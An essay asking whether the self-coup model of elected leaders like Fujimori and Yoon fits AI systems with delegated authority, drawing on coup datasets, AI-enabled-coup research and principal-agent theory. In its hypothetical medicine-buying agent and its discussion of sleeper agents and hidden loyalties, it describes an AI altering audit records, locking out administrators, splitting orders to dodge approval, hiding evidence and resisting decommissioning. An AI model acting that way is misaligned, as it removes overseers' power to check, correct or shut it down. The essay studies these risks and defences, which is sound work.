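# Does the self-coup model apply to AI systems? How elected incumbents and AI systems with delegated authority differ

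## Self-coups and delegated authority: the two things compared

A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting chief executive to keep or expand power by disabling another branch of government or an election. The Spanish word for it, *autogolpe*, became common after Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress in 1992. Unlike other coup-makers, the leader of a self-coup already holds office lawfully and uses the powers of that office to remove the limits on them.

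Some writers on AI risk have applied the idea of a self-coup to AI systems. Governments and companies give these systems authority to advise, decide and act, and the writers worry that a system might use this lawfully granted authority to escape the control of the people who granted it, so that nobody could take the authority back. Whether the comparison holds depends on what a self-coup is, what it means to give an AI system authority, and which differences between a president and an AI system affect the outcome.

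### What makes something a self-coup

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) breaks the idea of a self-coup into parts. A self-coup is planned in advance, so a spontaneous riot does not qualify. The president or prime minister starts it. It is illegal and relies on coercion or the threat of it. It targets another branch of government, in practice the legislature or the courts, to stop that branch from working so that the leader keeps or gains power.

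A military coup, like a self-coup, involves planning, illegality and force, but it has different perpetrators and a different target. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a widely used list of coups, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. Under this definition, a security chief or cabinet minister who topples the president has also carried out a coup. In a self-coup, the president is the perpetrator. Civilians outside the government launch insurrections, though the line between an insurrection and a self-coup is sometimes unclear. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors class the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as a self-coup attempt, although civilians carried it out, because they conclude that President Trump instigated it to stop Congress from certifying an election he had lost.

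Self-coups are harder to distinguish from executive aggrandizement, the gradual and mostly legal weakening of checks on an elected executive. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo popularized the term. An aggrandizing president gets a friendly legislature to pass laws that widen his powers, relies on emergency decrees, or calls a referendum on a new constitution. The result can look much like that of a self-coup, but nobody sends troops, and a court may well approve each step. In 2017, for example, President Evo Morales of Bolivia got past his country's limit on presidential terms with the approval of the courts. That may have been bad for Bolivian democracy, but it was not a coup of any kind.

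### Peru, 1992

Fujimori won the presidency in June 1990 without a majority in either house of Congress. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994), Congress then delegated some of its power to him. In June 1991, Law 25327 allowed him to legislate by decree for 150 days on a few subjects, including job creation, private investment and "national pacification", which meant the war against the Shining Path guerrillas. Just before this authority expired in November, he issued many decrees, some of which expanded the army's powers. Congress had 30 days to accept, change or reject them. By 4 December it had passed a bill that repealed or altered some of them.

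Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat Congress's resistance to the anti-terrorism decrees as the trigger for Fujimori's self-coup. They also think he could have built a coalition to pass his laws but didn't want to. This fits a pattern the political scientist Gretchen Helmke has described, in which presidents have the strongest incentive to attack the legislature when their party is in the minority and they believe no deal is available.

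On 5 April 1992 Fujimori suspended the constitution and dissolved Congress. Troops occupied the legislature and the main courthouse, and the heads of both chambers were put under house arrest. The next day the armed forces announced their support. The government then issued a series of decrees, which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993) examines one by one. One decree dissolved Congress and transferred its functions to the government. The constitution set out a procedure for dissolving the lower house and prohibited dissolving the Senate, and the decree violated both provisions. On 9 April Fujimori removed 13 Supreme Court justices and the eight members of the constitutional tribunal. On 23 April he removed another 130 judges and prosecutors by a decree that also barred judges from challenging their dismissal through the usual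 constitutional remedy.

Foreign ministers of the Organization of American States met on 13 April and called for the immediate return of democratic institutions. In May Fujimori promised them an election for a new congress that would rewrite the constitution. His alliance won 44 of the new congress's 80 seats that November, in a vote that the largest opposition party boycotted. Voters approved the new constitution in October 1993. It allowed immediate re-election, which the old one had banned, and Fujimori won a second term in 1995.

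The case has all the defining parts of a self-coup, in this order: a legislature takes back some of the power it has granted, the president closes it by force, and decrees and elections then give the result a legal footing. The first step matters most for the comparison with AI. Congress had lent Fujimori power with a list of subjects, a deadline and a right of review, which is about as careful as a grant of authority gets. Congress used its right of review, and four months later Fujimori shut Congress down.

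### How often they happen, and how often they work

Published counts run from 31 events to 495, and the spread comes mostly from scholars counting different things.

Pion-Berlin and his co-authors started from a University of Illinois list of 943 coups and self-coups, removed cases that looked more like ordinary coups, and kept those that met the strict definition above. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who maintain the Colpus dataset of coups, counted only attempts by democratically elected leaders in *What is a self-coup* (The Conversation, 2024). Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, a research note in *International Studies Quarterly*, merged eight existing datasets with his own research and covered every kind of regime. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, counted "autocoups", which he defines as any extension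 of a leader's time in office beyond its original limit by extra-constitutional means. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, an article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, use the broadest definition. They include any event in which a ruling executive significantly reduces the constraints on his power, whether he is an elected prime minister or a dictator.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Events |
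|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Coercive, illegal moves by chief executives against another branch | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders | since 1945 | 46 |
| Zhu | Extensions of a leader's time in office | 1945–2023 | 83 |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegitimate power grabs by sitting leaders | 1950–2022 | 147 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | All incumbent takeovers, sudden or slow | 1918–2019 | 495 |

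Peru shows how much the definitions matter. Most scholars treat April 1992 as the textbook self-coup, but Zhu does not count it until the new constitution of 1993, because only then did Fujimori gain a right to stay longer. For the same reason, Zhu discarded 229 of the 279 cases he took from Baturo and Tolstrup, because the leaders in them had gathered power without trying to outstay their term. But he includes moves that may have broken no law, such as Vladimir Putin's switch from president to prime minister in 2008. Chin and Wright exclude changes made by constitutional procedure, which is why Morales is not on their list. Goldsmith requires suddenness, illegality and the leader's direct involvement, and he still found 90 more incidents that nearly met his criteria. These near-misses amount to more than half of the accepted cases, so the exact total is not a firm basis for conclusions.

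The success rates disagree too, and here the disagreement is more interesting. Chin and Wright report that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, against about half of ordinary coups. Zhu's figure is close to theirs, 64 of 83, or 77 percent. Yet in presidential democracies Pion-Berlin and colleagues find only 2 successes in 7 attempts. Dictators in their data succeeded 18 times out of 21, usually against legislatures and courts with little power to resist, and both of the attempts they found in parliamentary democracies worked as well. (Their percentages by regime type do not quite match their own counts, so the breakdown needs some caution.)

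Seven cases is a small sample, and recoding one of them would move the rate by 14 points. The two groups of researchers also study different behaviour. Chin and Wright include a good deal of election interference and many attacks on opposition parties, and only about a quarter of their cases involve an emergency declaration. Pion-Berlin and his co-authors study leaders who openly coerce a working legislature or court. The two studies together don't establish a law, but it is plausible that an open assault on institutions with real power of their own fails fairly often and that quieter methods usually work.

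Zhu's breakdown by method supports the same conclusion. All ten attempts to remove term limits succeeded, while all three refusals to accept an election defeat failed. He doubts that legality explains the difference, because several methods that never failed, such as cancelling elections, were flagrant violations. He thinks the leader's prior control of the courts, the legislature and the security forces decides the outcome. That control lets a president break the rules openly, and even a clever legal pretext may not be enough without it.

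### Leaders try when they expect to win

All of these rates are inflated because they cover only leaders who chose to attempt a self-coup. As Chin and Wright point out, a president who attempts one presumably believes it has a good chance of succeeding.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a leader gains G if he succeeds and loses L if he fails, both measured against leaving things as they are. If he estimates his chance of success at p, his average gain from trying is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(G + L). If L is four times G, he should try only when p is above 80 percent. Leaders who judged their odds correctly and followed this rule would succeed in more than 80 percent of their attempts, even if the typical president had no chance of success.

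The four-to-one ratio is only an illustration, but a failed self-coup does have serious consequences for the leader. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed self-coup, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to agree to new elections in which he would not stand.

Selection cannot fully explain why self-coups succeed more often. People who plot ordinary coups also choose their moment, and they may die if they fail, yet only half of their attempts work. Incumbency itself must help. Zhu suggests that it gives leaders direct access to state resources, time to win over other elites, the cover of legal procedure, and influence over the judges, legislators and commanders who would otherwise resist.

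Leaders also misjudge their odds. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, apparently without first securing the support of his own party's leaders, which Chin and Wright call very unusual. Within hours, 190 legislators, including some from his party, voted unanimously against him. He backed down after six hours, and the Constitutional Court confirmed his removal the following April. The German research institute GIGA (2025) reports that the planning went back to March 2024. If Yoon had dropped the idea in November, no dataset would list him. Because the counts omit plans that leaders quietly abandon, nobody knows how many incumbents considered a self-coup and decided against it because of the odds.

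So the figure of four in five is a poor guide to how a randomly chosen incumbent would fare, and it can't be used to estimate the odds for an AI system. The selection effect may apply to AI systems, though. A system that could judge its chances well, and acted only when they were good, would make few failed attempts that could serve as a warning. There would be many more of these if the system judged its chances badly.

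### What it means to give an AI system authority

Delegated authority is the power to decide or act that a person or body, the principal, grants within stated limits and may withdraw. The holder acts on the principal's behalf. Peru's Law 25327 delegated authority in this sense, with Congress as the principal and Fujimori as the holder.

The amount of authority delegated to AI systems varies a lot. For example, a health ministry that buys medicines for public hospitals could give an AI system any of three grades of authority.

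- **Advising.** The system forecasts demand and ranks the suppliers. An official reads the ranking and signs the order, or doesn't.
- **Deciding within a scope.** The system places orders itself, up to a fixed sum and only with approved suppliers. Those orders bind the ministry without anyone's signature on each one.
- **Acting through tools.** The ministry gives the system a goal, such as keeping hospitals stocked through the winter, along with access to email, the payment system and the supplier database. The system works out the steps for itself. It negotiates, pays, reschedules deliveries and sends instructions to warehouse staff, and officials look at the results afterwards. A system of this sort is an AI agent.

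The step from deciding to acting is bigger than it looks. A ministry that lets a system place small orders knows in advance what kind of thing the system will do, whereas one that hands over a goal and a set of tools knows only what it wants and what the system can reach, and learns of the particular acts later, if it checks. The grades also describe the authority formally granted, which is not always the authority the system has in practice. An official who signs three hundred recommendations a day without reading them is letting an advisory system make the decisions, perhaps without realizing it.

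The literal definition of a self-coup excludes all of these systems, because none of them is a chief executive. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, an official within the state who unseats a president has staged an ordinary coup, and an AI system working for a ministry looks more like that official than like the president. Anyone who applies the self-coup model to AI is therefore using a looser pattern. In this pattern, a system that holds authority lawfully takes a step its principal has not authorized. The step disables a person or body entitled to check the system or withdraw its authority, and the system's power lasts or grows as a result. The medicine-buying agent, for example, might do this by altering the records that auditors rely on or changing the passwords the ministry needs to shut it off.

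Loosening the model in this way may remove coercion from it. Fujimori needed tanks to keep legislators out of their building, whereas locking an administrator out of an account takes no force. Intention is also a problem, because a self-coup has a purpose and people disagree about whether AI systems have purposes in any full sense. The pattern still applies without settling that question, because an auditor who has lost the records is equally unable to check them whether or not the system altered them on purpose.

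Executive aggrandizement has a counterpart here too, though a less dramatic one. The ministry raises the spending limit, then adds more hospitals, then stops reviewing the weekly report because nothing has ever been wrong with it. Its officials approve every step and the system never breaks a rule, but after a few years the ministry may no longer employ anyone who knows how to buy medicines.

### Who ends up with the power

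The term "AI coup" covers two different events. In one, a human leader uses AI systems to take power. A president whose soldiers and civil servants might refuse an illegal order could replace some of them with systems that carry it out. That would be a self-coup by the ordinary definition, and political scientists could describe it with existing models. In the other, the AI system itself ends up with power that its principals, including the president, can no longer withdraw. Whether the self-coup model applies to AI systems is a question about this second event.

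The two can happen together. A leader might use AI systems to sideline a legislature and then find that he cannot remove the systems. A practical test is who could still order the systems to stop, and be obeyed, afterwards. If the leader could, he has carried out a self-coup. If nobody could, power has passed to the AI systems, whatever he intended.

### Which differences count

An AI system differs from an elected president in many ways, most of which are irrelevant here. For example, it has no birthplace, and it has no spouse who could come under criminal investigation. Yoon's spouse did, though, and his former defence minister has testified that this affected the timing of martial law. A difference matters to the comparison only if it affects something that makes self-coups succeed or fail.

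The cases above give a fair idea of what those things are. Incumbents bring four resources to a self-coup.

The first is a mandate, the claim to rule that comes from winning an election. Fujimori appealed to his the day after he closed Congress, when he accused party leaders on television of working against "the efforts of the people and the government". The second is legal office, which let him sign decrees and command the army. The third is a following, members of the public who support a leader and will defend him when someone challenges him. In January 2025, after a Seoul court issued a detention warrant for Yoon, a crowd of his supporters overpowered the police, broke into the courthouse and searched for the judge. The fourth is loyal subordinates, the people inside the state who carry out the leader's orders. During his presidency, Yoon had placed alumni of his old high school in key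 posts in the military, the police, the intelligence service and the prosecutors' office, and GIGA judges that a less amateurish attempt with the same loyalists might have worked.

If an AI system with delegated authority lacks one of these resources, the self-coup model is in trouble only if the system has nothing else that does the same job. A president cannot be at the legislature, the courthouse and the television station on the same night, so he needs officers who will obey him, but an AI system may not be limited in this way.

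## The view that the self-coup model fits AI systems

The case for applying the self-coup model to AI systems starts from the power-seeker's position. Soldiers and officials respond to orders from the top of their organization, and on this view it makes little difference how the person or system giving the orders got there. Past self-coups give this view some support, since the dictators in Pion-Berlin and his co-authors' data usually succeeded without any real mandate from voters. These dictators also faced weak legislatures and courts, so their success shows that a leader can manage without a mandate, but not that a mandate is useless.

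### What the like-for-like claim compares

In *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing their longer report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare two sequences of events. In an AI takeover, humanity develops superhuman AI that is misaligned (its aims differ from those its developers intended) and seeks power, and the AI seizes power for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, humanity also develops superhuman AI, but a small group controls it and the AI seizes power for that group. The three write that their detailed coup scenarios "largely translate like-for-like" to AI takeover. In a footnote, they recommend working out coup scenarios in detail, using the existing literature on coups, to make AI takeover scenarios more concrete.

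Both of these sequences involve superhuman AI. The president is one of the people who might use it, along with military officials and the heads of AI companies, so the claim doesn't compare an AI system with a president. Whether the claim supports the self-coup model depends on the scenarios themselves.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes four ways to take power with military AI. A leader could get the armed forces to deploy robots that obey him personally. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the military later buys. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could take over the military's machines. Someone could also secretly build their own army. The report also covers more conventional coups, in which AI helps with strategy, propaganda and surveillance.

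Hacking and secret armies work almost the same way in an AI takeover as in an AI-enabled coup, because in both the AI does most of the work and nobody needs to hold office. Hidden loyalties carry over fairly well too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson in August 2025 for the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, suggested that an AI with a secret loyalty is basically the same as an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

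The obedient-robots scenario is the only military one that starts from high office, and it applies least well to AI systems. A president gets the robots by insisting that the armed forces must obey their commander-in-chief, and an AI system has no such entitlement. The like-for-like claim therefore gives good support to the idea that an AI takeover would resemble a coup, but much weaker support to the idea that it would resemble a *self*-coup.

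The terms are also a problem. Davidson told Filan that "executive coup", his preferred phrase, means the same as "self-coup". But his main example is Venezuela, where the head of state filled the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changed the law over many years. Most of that is executive aggrandizement, unlike Fujimori's self-coup, in which he closed Congress in a night.

### How an incumbent gets away with it

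A stronger argument for the model concerns the way incumbents take power, and it needs no superhuman technology.

A president who wants to keep power doesn't have to build an organization first. His orders already reach every ministry and army base, and the people who receive them have good reasons to comply, since a state whose officials ignored the chain of command would soon stop working. He has more discretion in an emergency, when officials who would normally ask a lawyer about an order may carry it out at once if they believe there is no time to ask.

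An elected incumbent can also choose steps that have a respectable explanation. In the AXRP interview, Davidson imagines a president who demands, during a crisis with China, that the army's new robots follow his commands. The president can argue that drones have never checked the legality of their instructions and that the constitution makes him commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks this would violate the intent of the US constitution but isn't confident that the text forbids it. Anyone who objects therefore has to win a legal argument to avoid sounding partisan.

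Courts take months to decide such arguments, and voters may have to wait years for an election. By the time a court rules, the president may have replaced the officials who would have enforced the ruling. Some checks are faster. South Korea's legislators voted against Yoon's martial law months before the Constitutional Court ruled on his removal. The greatest threat to an incumbent who relies on delay is a body that can stop him by holding one vote.

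Finally, he needs surprisingly little active help. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, political scientist Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. According to Singh, officers in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on what he thinks the others will do.

Suppose that ten commanders all privately oppose a president's power grab. Any five of them acting together can stop it, but anyone who resists in a smaller group goes to prison. If each commander expects the other nine to resist, resisting is safe and the power grab fails. If each expects the others to stay in barracks, all ten stay there to avoid prison and the president wins. The two cases differ only in what the commanders expect of each other. This is why coup-makers capture radio stations and announce that the army is already behind them. Singh also describes a tactic in which plotters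 summon the senior officers, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone speaks up.

Filan found it hard to believe that a minority of the army could win this way, since the other side would have more guns. Davidson agreed that it couldn't if the majority knew they were united. But he thought 10 percent of the forces, a figure he used as an illustration and not a measured threshold, would be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing. Singh's theory is about soldiers who overthrow governments, but it should apply at least as well to a sitting president, because officers start out expecting each other to obey him.

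People may stop acquiescing once the new rulers have to govern. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society had stopped cooperating. He expects that sufficiently advanced AI would weaken this constraint by doing the work of people who refuse to cooperate.

Ambiguity and deterrence don't always go together. A president whose every step is arguably legal practices executive aggrandizement, and may never need to deter anyone. Fujimori, by contrast, openly broke the constitution and relied on troops. The argument from office covers both methods, so it is broader than the self-coup model.

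### The same steps taken by an AI system

Any holder with the same authority could take some of these steps, but others depend on something about the human who holds the office. The table sorts them, with a final row for motive, which has been assumed so far.

| Step | What it depends on for a president | Can an AI system with authority to act do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Give orders through normal channels | The office | Yes, within the scope of its authority |
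| Choose steps that have an innocent explanation | The office, whose powers are broad and vague, and the leader's judgement | Yes, and an overstep may look like a technical fault |
| Act before a check can respond | Mostly speed | Yes, if nobody reviews its actions first |
| Persuade opponents that resistance is hopeless | The office, because everyone expects others to obey its holder | Not in its own name |
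| Keep force in reserve | The office, which commands the army | Only if it operates weapons or can direct those who do |
| Want to keep the power | The human being | Only if it has aims that its principals would reject |

The first three rows are the best evidence for the model. According to an article on presidential power from Executive Functions, people run the US executive branch largely by writing memos and sending emails. A system that can operate a computer can do both. The agent from the previous section that buys medicines for a health ministry already instructs warehouses and pays suppliers, and the warehouse staff don't ask whether a human approved each message. As long as they comply, the agent's authority works just as a minister's would.

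The limits on delegated authority matter more for an AI agent than for a president, because they can be more precise. Presidential powers are often defined in general phrases such as "national security", which lawyers can stretch. A ministry can limit its agent to spending a fixed sum with a list of approved suppliers, so a payment to anyone else obviously breaks the rule. But officials will first assume that the payment was a bug rather than a bid for power, and they may correct it and carry on.

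An agent can also act far faster than the people who check it. Forethought expects advanced systems to be able to do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in a day. This gives the agent an advantage over an official who reads its reports weekly, but not over a control that blocks a payment until someone approves it. Speed helps an incumbent only against checks that come after the act, and a principal can decide in advance whether to check before or after.

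The analogy weakens at the fourth row. Suppose that the medicine-buying agent has locked the ministry's administrators out of its account, and that ten department heads find out. Each wants it switched off, has good reason to think that the other nine agree, and doesn't expect a colleague to report them for opposing it. A president is protected by the expectation that everyone else will obey him, but the agent has no such protection. It might gain that protection if it developed a following, with enough people depending on it or believing in it.

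An AI system could instead work through people whom others do obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers planning a coup hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. An adviser pursuing its own aims could send the same messages without any hacking. Even so, the soldiers would be following the generals named in the messages, and an AI that steers a leader in this way looks more like a powerful minister than a president.

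The agent might also keep people from acting by keeping them ignorant. If it writes the reports, the department heads may never learn about the lockout. This is a weaker position than a president's, because people who have been fooled may act as soon as they discover the truth, while opponents a president has deterred stay deterred even when they know what he has done. Davidson makes a similar comparison between presidents and company executives in the AXRP interview. A president can pursue loyal AI systems openly, but an executive who hides a loyalty in a company's models has to worry that someone will test an old copy five years later and expose the plan. An AI system that wanted power for itself would be in the executive's position, at least until it had enough force or enough people depending on it to stop hiding.

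### Whether an AI system would want to keep power

All the historical evidence behind this argument concerns human leaders, who have familiar reasons to hold on to office. They enjoy power, they distrust their successors, and some expect to be prosecuted when they leave. The main objection to the model is that extending it to an AI system that holds authority for itself requires the added assumption that the system has aims its principals would reject.

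The second step in Davidson and colleagues' sequence for AI takeover is the premise that the AI is misaligned and power-seeking, which they don't set out to prove. They wrote the Forethought report so that its conclusions about coups would hold whether or not developers learn to align AI. If developers succeed, someone could align a system to himself and use it to take power. If they fail without noticing, someone could still attempt a coup with a system that only seems loyal, and might succeed until the system displaced him. Davidson adds in the interview that a president would be foolish to give a robot army to an AI he knew was misaligned, so the dangerous case is one in which he wrongly believes it is loyal.

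That reasoning protects the claim about human coups. It leaves open how likely it is that the system is misaligned in the first place.

The closest thing to direct evidence in the report is a set of experiments on "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. The experiments suggest that a system could keep a hidden aim while appearing to behave well. But the researchers put the hidden behaviour there on purpose, so the results don't show how often a system would acquire such an aim by accident. In April 2025 Forethought itself described the deception that developers could train into AI systems as basic and easy to discover.

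Davidson also thinks that developers will be able to build secret loyalties into AI systems before those systems can scheme successfully for their own ends. A developer could have a million capable systems work out how to pass every test and then train the model accordingly, whereas a scheming system would have to work out its situation and pass the tests without preparation. If he is right, there could be a period in which AI-enabled coups are possible but AI takeovers are not.

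The more general argument for the premise is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. An agent told to keep hospitals stocked through the winter will do worse if the ministry freezes its budget in January. If its training rewarded only full shelves, it might treat the freeze as an obstacle and get round it, for example by splitting large orders into small ones that need no approval. It could do this without ambition or any dislike of officials, just by pursuing the goal harder than the ministry wanted.

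Some steps therefore require stronger assumptions than others. Badly specified goals are enough to explain an agent that exceeds its budget or acts before anyone has checked. A system must understand its own position and plan around its overseers to hide the evidence for years, or to work out which officials could shut it down and arrange for them not to. Those later steps would make the episode resemble a self-coup rather than an accounting scandal.

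Defenders of the model can answer that the human version needs a premise about motives too. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has published a story in which the head of an AI company takes over the world. The group says it assumes a power-hungry chief executive, and it leaves readers to judge how dubious that assumption is.

The answer is fair, but the evidence for the two premises is very different. Past self-coups show that some people in high office want to keep power illegally, so the uncertainty is whether a particular person does. For AI systems, it is uncertain whether the motive would arise at all, and how often. The self-coup literature can't settle that because every case in it involves a human leader.

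Other writers treat the human and AI cases separately. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could centralize power because rulers would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse or officials who might stall. The post assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, which it calls "a tall ask". This assumption rules out an AI holding power for itself. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a list of ways the next few years could go wrong, has separate entries for AI disempowering humans and for a few people taking over a democratic country.

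Listing them separately is compatible with the like-for-like claim, since two disasters can share a mechanism. Whether to treat them together depends partly on which defences work against each. Davidson and colleagues point out that many of the same measures work against both, including audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of what AI systems do, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. They also recommend sharing powerful AI capabilities with many independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. That makes sense as protection against a president or chief executive, but if the system itself is misaligned, giving it to more ministries, auditors and companies would let it act from more places.

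## The view that borrowed authority makes the model a poor fit

An elected president holds his powers for a fixed term, and a colleague who dislikes how he uses them can't simply take them back. An AI system has only the powers someone has lent it. If this difference is as important as it looks, the self-coup model fits AI systems badly, even if their methods are similar to a president's.

Peru supports this view, even though Congress had lent Fujimori the authority to legislate by decree, because his office came from the voters and the constitution. The decree authority had already expired on schedule when he closed Congress, and the troops obeyed him because he was their commander-in-chief. Someone who had held only the decree power would have been a private citizen by then and could not have sent troops.

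An AI agent is in that citizen's position. The agent that buys medicines for a health ministry has a spending limit, a list of suppliers and some passwords. A named official approved each of them, and the agent logs what it does. It isn't a legal person, and the warehouse staff follow its messages only because the ministry backs them. If the ministry withdraws the grant, the agent has no office from which to give orders. Congress's careful terms failed to restrain Fujimori, but the same terms might restrain a system that has only delegated authority.

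### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. On their account, people who fear losing control of AI expect increasingly capable systems to acquire more and more power, which then leads to that loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to despair of preventing systems from gaining power, so they try to align them, hoping that powerful AI will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and instead want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

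A president commands the army regardless of talent, but an AI system that can only read one database has no comparable power, however capable it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from cybersecurity and safety engineering to having a human approve every action. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the arrangement to lose out to a less safe competitor. In the health ministry, "least privilege", the rule that a system gets only the access its task requires, would let the agent pay approved suppliers but not open the payroll. A circuit breaker would halt purchases when a day's spending passed a set limit. The ministry could also make orders cancellable for 48 hours, so that a mistake or deliberate misuse did no lasting harm.

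A president can replace the official who enforces a limit like this, but the agent can't, as long as the limit is outside its reach. Narayanan and Kapoor make this the core of their position in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They add that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

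The argument has some large exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they think needs its own analysis. That's reasonable in an essay about the economy, but a self-coup is easiest to imagine in a military setting. They also say control is much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded. A system that could talk officials into raising its spending limit would not need to break the limit. The guide also concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves.

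In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that external controls are valuable early on, while AI is close to human level, but will fail against something much more capable. It compares the later stage to espionage. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies.

The comparison is reasonable for a very capable system, but it gives little support to the self-coup model. A spy inside the CIA also works on borrowed authority. The agency would cancel his clearance as soon as it discovered him, so unlike a president, he has to hide.

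### What an agent gains from being hard to watch

Economists have studied borrowed authority for decades in principal-agent theory. The agent knows things the principal doesn't (hidden information) and does things the principal can't see (hidden action), and can profit from both. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the law of agency to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

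A small example shows where the profit comes from and what limits it. Suppose the ministry still employs a human buyer, who considers the effort of buying carefully worth $100 a month. The hospitals stay fully stocked in 90 percent of months if he takes care and in 60 percent if he doesn't. The ministry can see whether anything runs out but not how careful he was, and it can't fine him, so it pays him a bonus B in each month when nothing runs out. Taking care raises his chance of the bonus by 30 points, so he will do it only if 0.3 × B is at least $100, which means a bonus of at least about $333. With that bonus, he collects an average of 0.9 × $333, or $300 a month, for effort worth $100. Economists call the extra $200 an agency rent.

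If the ministry also checks how he compared suppliers, and a careless buyer passes both checks in only 30 percent of months, the necessary bonus falls to about $167 and the rent to $50. The rent would be zero if the ministry could see everything. Competition can also shrink rents, since a buyer who profits from knowing the suppliers' real prices may lose his job to someone who will share them.

In 2019, a dispute began over whether this theory makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and some come to seek influence. One of his examples is close to the self-coup pattern: an automated law-enforcement system abruptly starts seizing resources and resisting attempts to decommission it.

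The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, that he knew of no support for losses on that scale in the large literature on agency problems. He finds it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the activity. An agent that does twice as much for its principal might keep twice as much, which leaves the principal better off. The literature hasn't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and argues it's far from obvious that the child does worse with smarter ones.

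In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined how far the theory can be relied on. (Davidson is the Tom Davidson who later wrote about AI-enabled coups.) They asked Christiano, who said his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents, because systems could collect ordinary ones for years and use the accumulated influence afterwards. The theory covers how much the agent keeps but not what it later does with it. For example, an employee's shirking is an agency rent, but saving his wages to buy a gun and shoot his employer is not.

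Carlier and Davidson also found that the models leave out most of what makes the AI case frightening. Nearly all assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. After extensive searching, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable. This assumption matters most for self-coups, because a theory that takes working courts for granted can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to disable them.

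Stuart Armstrong made a related point in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Advisers have deposed child rulers, yet economists rarely, if ever, list being deposed among agency problems. A commenter replied that the useful comparison is how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones. That seems right, and the comparison would test Hanson's example better than papers about sales commissions would.

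Hanson replied that critics can always object to a theory's assumptions, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents should have to show it. He has a point about the burden of argument, but the models he appeals to were built for sales staff and company directors, and the finding of "modest rents" is about people who stay in the principal-agent relationship.

One of Carlier and Davidson's footnotes supports the borrowed-authority view better than the main debate does. People switch some AI systems off after each run, which makes it hard for those systems to carry gains forward. The human buyer can save his $200 every month for twenty years, but an agent with no account of its own and no memory of the previous day has nowhere to keep the money. The ministry would lose this protection if it gave the agent a lasting memory and a budget that rolls over, and it has good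 practical reasons to do both.

### Agencies that know more than the legislature

For about a century, legislatures have delegated to agents that know more than they do, though economists may rarely model this kind of relationship. Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law, the body of rules that governs public agencies, offers lessons for delegating to AI. Congress creates an agency because it lacks the expertise to do the job itself. The agency may then drift from its purpose, perhaps because the industry it regulates has captured it. Congress and the courts have to supervise the agency despite having less expertise.

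US law deals with this partly by restricting what Congress can delegate. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major significance. Courts also review what agencies do. A judge who doesn't know whether a pollution limit is correct can still check that the agency considered the whole record and gave the reasons it actually acted on, not excuses it made up later. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and take comments from the people affected.

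The ministry could copy most of this. It could give the agent a written purpose, reserve some decisions for people (such as which hospital goes short in a national shortage), and make the agent record its reasons for each large order before placing it. Caputo suggests that humans might design critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous military AI themselves, or at least closely supervise their design. He also thinks AI might eventually be easier to review than officials, because researchers are developing ways to inspect a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning.

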